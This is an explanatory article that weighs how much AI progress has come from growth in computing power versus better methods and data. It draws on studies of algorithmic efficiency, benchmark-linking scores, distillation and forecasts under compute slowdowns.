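While the computing behind AI systems grew, researchers also improved their methods, collected better data and raised far more money. They can only estimate how much each contributed by comparing old and new models, because nobody can repeat a whole field's work with modern methods on 2012 chips and again with 2012 methods on modern chips.

### Effective computing

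Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, combined hardware and methods in one quantity, effective computing. They asked how many operations a developer would have needed to scale up the models of 2012 until they matched those of 2018, using more data and larger networks but no cleverer ideas. In general,

effective computing = physical computing × gain from better methods

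The two growth rates therefore multiply. If developers use five times as many operations each year, and better methods let each operation achieve three times as much, effective computing grows 15-fold. Logarithms turn the multiplication into an addition, which gives each factor a share:

log 5 ÷ log 15 ≈ 59%

By this measure, computing accounts for 59% of the growth and methods for 41%. Better chips contribute only about 15 percentage points of the 59, since a dollar buys about 49% more chip performance each year and log 1.49 ÷ log 15 is about 15%. Most of the other 44 points come from higher spending.

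These shares of growth don't show what would have happened if one factor had stood still. In this example, effective computing would grow about 50,000-fold over four years. With physical computing fixed, effective computing would grow 81-fold, but only if researchers kept finding better methods at the same pace without larger machines, and whether they could is the main point in dispute.

*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, relies on effective computing but lists several things it leaves out. Some operations must run one after another, so extra chips can't replace faster ones. A method may help more in large training runs than in small ones. Better methods may also do more to reduce the computing needed for existing abilities than to create new ones.

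### Estimates from image and language models

Hernandez and Brown looked for the least computing needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet by training later networks until each one reached it. In 2019 EfficientNet needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet to reach that accuracy, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. EfficientNet used half as many operations for each pass through the images and needed about 4 passes instead of 90. Under the original version of Moore's law, chips would have become about 11 times as efficient over the same period.

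Between 2012 and 2018, the computing used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, while methods became 25 times as efficient. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the two to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective computing. Physical computing accounts for about 80% of that increase on a logarithmic scale. They thought the 25-fold estimate was too low because it leaves out the progress that made AlexNet possible. Nobody had tried to reach AlexNet's accuracy with older methods, which might have taken an enormous amount of computing.

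The result also depends on the chosen target accuracy, which can change the estimated pace about tenfold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an old network can reach an easy target with a little more computing, which makes better methods look unimportant. The same network might never reach a hard target, which makes better methods look like the whole explanation.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted one formula to about a hundred image networks. They estimated that better methods halve the computing needed every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. They attributed about 45% of the progress to computing, 45% to methods and 10% to data.

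They calculated these percentages with Shapley values, which average each ingredient's contribution over every possible order of adding the ingredients. Suppose a network gets 50% of pictures right, and more computing alone raises this to 60%, better methods alone to 65%, and both together to 85%. Computing adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 15. The value for methods is 20. Ten of the 35 points appear only when the two are combined, and the calculation splits them equally. The equal split is a fair convention, but no experiment could confirm it.

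In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. They concluded that growth in computing had contributed more than better methods. Halving every eight months amounts to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over the period, while computing grew about ten-million-fold, so computing accounts for about 62% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

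Anson Ho, who led that work, has since questioned its assumption that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. He explains in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that if the laboratories with the most computing power also have the best methods, the data can't fully separate the effects of the two. Ho cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true pace could be as much as nine times slower.

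### One score for many benchmarks

Benchmarks saturate quickly, so a model from 2020 and one from 2025 have rarely taken the same informative test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked 38 benchmarks by assuming that each model has one level of capability, m, and each benchmark one level of difficulty, d:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (m − d)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. The steepness, s, determines how quickly scores rise around that point. With s = 3, a model scores 82% if its capability is half a unit above the difficulty and 18% if it is half a unit below. Software finds the values that best fit all the results together. Two models that never took the same test can be compared if other models took both of their tests.

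Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, but on a different scale. In its September 2026 figures, GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra scores 167. On the original scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, and the best score rose by about 0.55 a year.

To find out how much of this came from computing, Ho and colleagues looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, Meta used the same methods and data but different amounts of computing. On average, capability rose by 0.168 times the natural logarithm of computing:

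0.168 × ln 5 ≈ 0.27 per year at fivefold growth

That is about half of the yearly improvement. They attributed about 0.30 a year to better methods and data, equivalent to a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency (e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6).

The split is very uncertain because it relies on only 12 models. Two of the families showed yearly gains of fourfold and fivefold, but the third showed a 20-fold gain, and the full range runs from no gain to 50-fold. Methods and data might add from 0.1 to 0.5 a year. If computing supplied the rest of the 0.55, its share would be between 9% and 82%.

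A single score helps show whether general progress has sped up or slowed down. The best scores rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, although the test used to detect this change often gave false positives on simulated data. Scores also rise with METR's time horizons, so they seem to measure more than skill at short questions.

A single overall capability score doesn't show differences between skills, so the effect of computing on face recognition, for example, has to be measured with face recognition tests. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images. The benchmarks behind the score probably give more weight to mathematics and reasoning, and they leave out speed and price.

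### Why catching up looks faster

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher found the first model to reach it and the later models that reached it with less computing for training. The computing needed fell about 57-fold a year on a weighted average and 16-fold at the median level.

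Catching up with the best models can be much faster than improving on them. Once a large model exists, developers can train a smaller one on its answers, which is called distillation. According to Ho, DistilBERT kept 97% of the original BERT model's ability with 3% of the training computing. That is a 33-fold gain in efficiency only if the calculation leaves out the computing used to train BERT. Distillation couldn't have produced the first model of that quality with 3% of the computing.

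Scher compares two language models from Alibaba's Qwen series. The newer one came out about seven and a half months later, used roughly a tenth of the training computing and got better results. It also wrote out much longer reasoning, so it needed more computing at inference, which offset some of the saving in training.

The estimates for individual levels vary too much to be reliable, ranging from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year in the full version on LessWrong. One critic suspected that unusually inefficient models, such as xAI's Grok 3, had raised the average. When Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the weighted average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew that claim. Comparing models released close together can still give implausible rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training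 computation, a rate of progress that would reach 240-million-fold if it continued for a year.

Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Ho's is 10-fold, with an interval of 2 to 50. Both include improvements made after pre-training, which the 2024 language study left out.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small transformers and removed improvements one at a time to measure how much computing each had saved. Most had saved less than half. They also compared transformers with LSTMs, an older language network that reads text one token after another. Multiplying the separately measured gains predicted that all the changes together would cut computing by a factor of 21.7, but the measured factor was only 7.9. Some improvements evidently solve the same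 problem, so combining them saves less than expected.

These gains were far too small to explain a 22,000-fold improvement. The missing explanation may be that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. In larger experiments, its error fell more steeply than the LSTM's as computing increased.

Suppose that two methods have the same error at some starting amount of computing, and that the error above the floor falls with b = 0.06 for the old method and b = 0.09 for the new one. When the new method uses r times the starting amount, the old method needs r^(0.09 ÷ 0.06), or r^1.5, to match it:

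| Computing used by the new method | Computing the old method needs | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | none |
| 100× | 1,000× | 10-fold |
| 10,000× | 1,000,000× | 100-fold |

Going from the first row to the last requires no new inventions, but a researcher who compares the best models of each year would still see methods becoming more efficient.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their curves to 1.3e22 FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023. At that size, switching from LSTMs to transformers brought a 352-fold gain, Hoffmann's advice on balancing model size and data brought a 3.7-fold gain, and everything else brought a 2.6-fold gain, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The first two gains grow with compute, and they account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 1e16 FLOP, methods may have improved just 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain in hardware under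 Moore's law.

The measured pace of progress depends on the model used for comparison. A series of ever larger modern transformers improves by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but relative to a simpler transformer its advantage stays constant at twofold, so it shows no yearly improvement.

The experiments are good evidence that some methods scale better than others, but the figure of 352 is not robust. The models had at most 29 million parameters, and the LSTM results had to be extrapolated across a roughly 100,000-fold range of computing. Better tuning of the LSTMs could also narrow the gap.

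In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years to separate the effect of data from that of model design. At 1e19 FLOP, the newest collection reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 compared with the oldest, while the newest model design reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Multiplied together, these would be a 44-fold saving, but they measured a combined improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, so the two gains overlap.

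They warn that filtering out poor text may matter less for large models, which can learn from more of that text. Small experiments also don't measure the benefit of the many design changes that made large training runs stable or fast enough to finish. They used fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, so the result might be different for programming.

The table shows what share computing would have if it grew fivefold a year and methods improved at each estimated pace:

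| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain from methods | Computing's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Images, one fixed accuracy | 1.7× | 76% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language, extrapolated from small experiments | 2.1× | 68% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Images, many levels of accuracy | 2.5× | 64% |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Language, before later training | 2.8× | 61% |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Many benchmarks, including some later training | 6× | 47% |
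| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | 16× to 60× | 28% to 37% |

The higher figures include data, reinforcement learning and distillation, and the lower ones leave much of this out. An average of all six would therefore have no clear meaning.

### The case that hardware leads

People who think hardware matters most can accept that methods improved enormously, but argue that developers got most of the benefit of those methods because they could afford larger training runs. Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, but in Gundlach's curves much of its advantage appeared only as computing power grew.

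Finding good methods takes computing power too. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. A laboratory without enough chips for a large test can't tell which ones will work at that scale. Some ideas would also have seemed useless if researchers had tried them too early. Ho thinks reasoning training probably wouldn't have helped GPT-2, OpenAI's small language model from 2019.

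A comment on the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* goes further, arguing that most of the clever ideas would never have appeared if the price of computing had stayed constant, because researchers found them by trial and error. This resembles Sutton's lesson applied to the research itself. The claim is plausible, but we cannot rerun the past to test it. Researchers with less computing might have missed the transformer, or found methods that work better on small machines.

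### The case that methods and data lead

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, has argued for years against treating size as the main source of progress. She uses the term "hardware lottery" to describe cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, even if another idea is better. Neural networks needed many multiplications at once, which graphics chips happened to do well. On this view, hardware has strongly influenced which methods researchers adopt, so the success of large networks on graphics chips doesn't show that they are the best route to machine skill.

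Hooker (2024) asks whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Her later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, argues that the relationship between computing and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. Dubach (2026) reports two of the essay's examples in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23 with 8 billion beats BLOOM with 176 billion. Hooker found the same trend in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard.

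These examples show that a large model can become outdated quickly, but they are weaker evidence that methods and data, rather than more computing, made the difference. Developers often train small models for longer, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 22.5 times as many tokens as a 180-billion-parameter model uses just as many operations. The comparison therefore has to include the length of training.

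GPT-5 is a better example. It probably used less training computing than GPT-4.5 and still scored 0.56 higher on the original capability scale. At the average rate in the Llama families, a gain of that size would take about 28 times as much computing with unchanged methods. OpenAI hasn't published the training computing for either model, but if GPT-5 used a fifth of Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP, its training took about 1e26, and a commenter on Scher's post put GPT-4.5 at about 2e26.

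Much of GPT-5's advantage came from reasoning before it answers, which takes extra computing at inference. It may also have benefited indirectly from larger models. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3, an earlier reasoning model, from GPT-4.5. If GPT-5 learned from such models, some of the computing behind it isn't counted in its own total.

Ho nevertheless thinks that better data explain recent progress more easily than methods that improve with scale, because capability kept rising in a year when the computing used for training grew little. This is good evidence that progress can continue for a while without larger training runs, but it doesn't show that better methods and data could have produced today's models on 2012 hardware.

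### What happens if computing slows down

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that the length of tasks AI can complete keeps the same relationship to computing as in the past:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past computing growth) × future computing growth

The growth rates are logarithmic, so if computing doubles half as often, time horizons do too. The forecast uses only OpenAI's models. It follows the company's own spending plans to 2030 and holds the growth rate constant after that. Slower growth delays milestones that require high reliability the most, because the time horizon at 80% reliability is shorter than the one at 50% and has further to grow.

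The formula implies that methods will slow down along with computing. The Llama comparison suggests a different calculation, in which methods and data keep adding 0.30 a year by themselves. Suppose that spending stops growing, so that computing rises only 49% a year through better price-performance, and that horizons now double every four months:

| Assumption | Horizon doubles every | Time until tasks are ten times as long |
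|---|---|---|
| Computing still grows fivefold a year | 4 months | 1.1 years |
| Computing slows, methods keep their pace | 6 months | 1.7 years |
| Computing slows, methods slow in proportion | 16 months | 4.5 years |

The same slowdown in spending therefore delays progress by either about seven months or more than three years, depending on whether researchers can keep finding better methods without growth in computing power. Past progress doesn't show whether they can, because computing power grew the whole time.

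Assuming no slowdown, Ho and colleagues (2025) extrapolated to a 50% horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call this a naive forecast because a shortage of computing power could slow the trend and automated research could speed it up. Ho now thinks a self-sustaining acceleration is less likely than he once did, because automated researchers might find methods that help only in larger training runs. But he expects this limit to matter less if automated researchers can make progress by improving data.

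Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and computing, which fits his doubts about the rising cost of reinforcement learning. His forecast would be too pessimistic if better methods made each attempt more informative, or if revenue continued to fund much larger machines. The forecast could be right even if chips kept improving on schedule.

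### Cheaper old results and more expensive new ones

If better methods cut the operations needed to train a model of a given quality threefold a year, and each dollar buys 49% more operations each year, the cost of training such a model falls about 4.5-fold a year. Better chips account for about 27% of that fall on a logarithmic scale. Meanwhile, the cost of training the leading model rises about 3.5-fold a year.

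Suppose the best model costs $1 billion to train today. After three years at these rates, a developer could match it for about $11 million, while the new best model would cost about $43 billion. A company that only needs today's abilities can save a great deal by waiting, but one that wants to have the best model has to spend more each year.

Running a model gets cheaper as well. Scher cites another 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Better methods account for about threefold a year, after adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware. Prices per token have fallen faster, with estimates of 9-fold, 40-fold and 900-fold at three levels of capability. These figures overstate the saving when newer models use more tokens per answer.

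*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that the threefold figure matches the estimates for training only by coincidence, and attributes the falling cost of running models mostly to distillation. If distillation is the main cause, cheap small models depend partly on expensive large ones, and prices would eventually fall more slowly if companies stopped building larger models.
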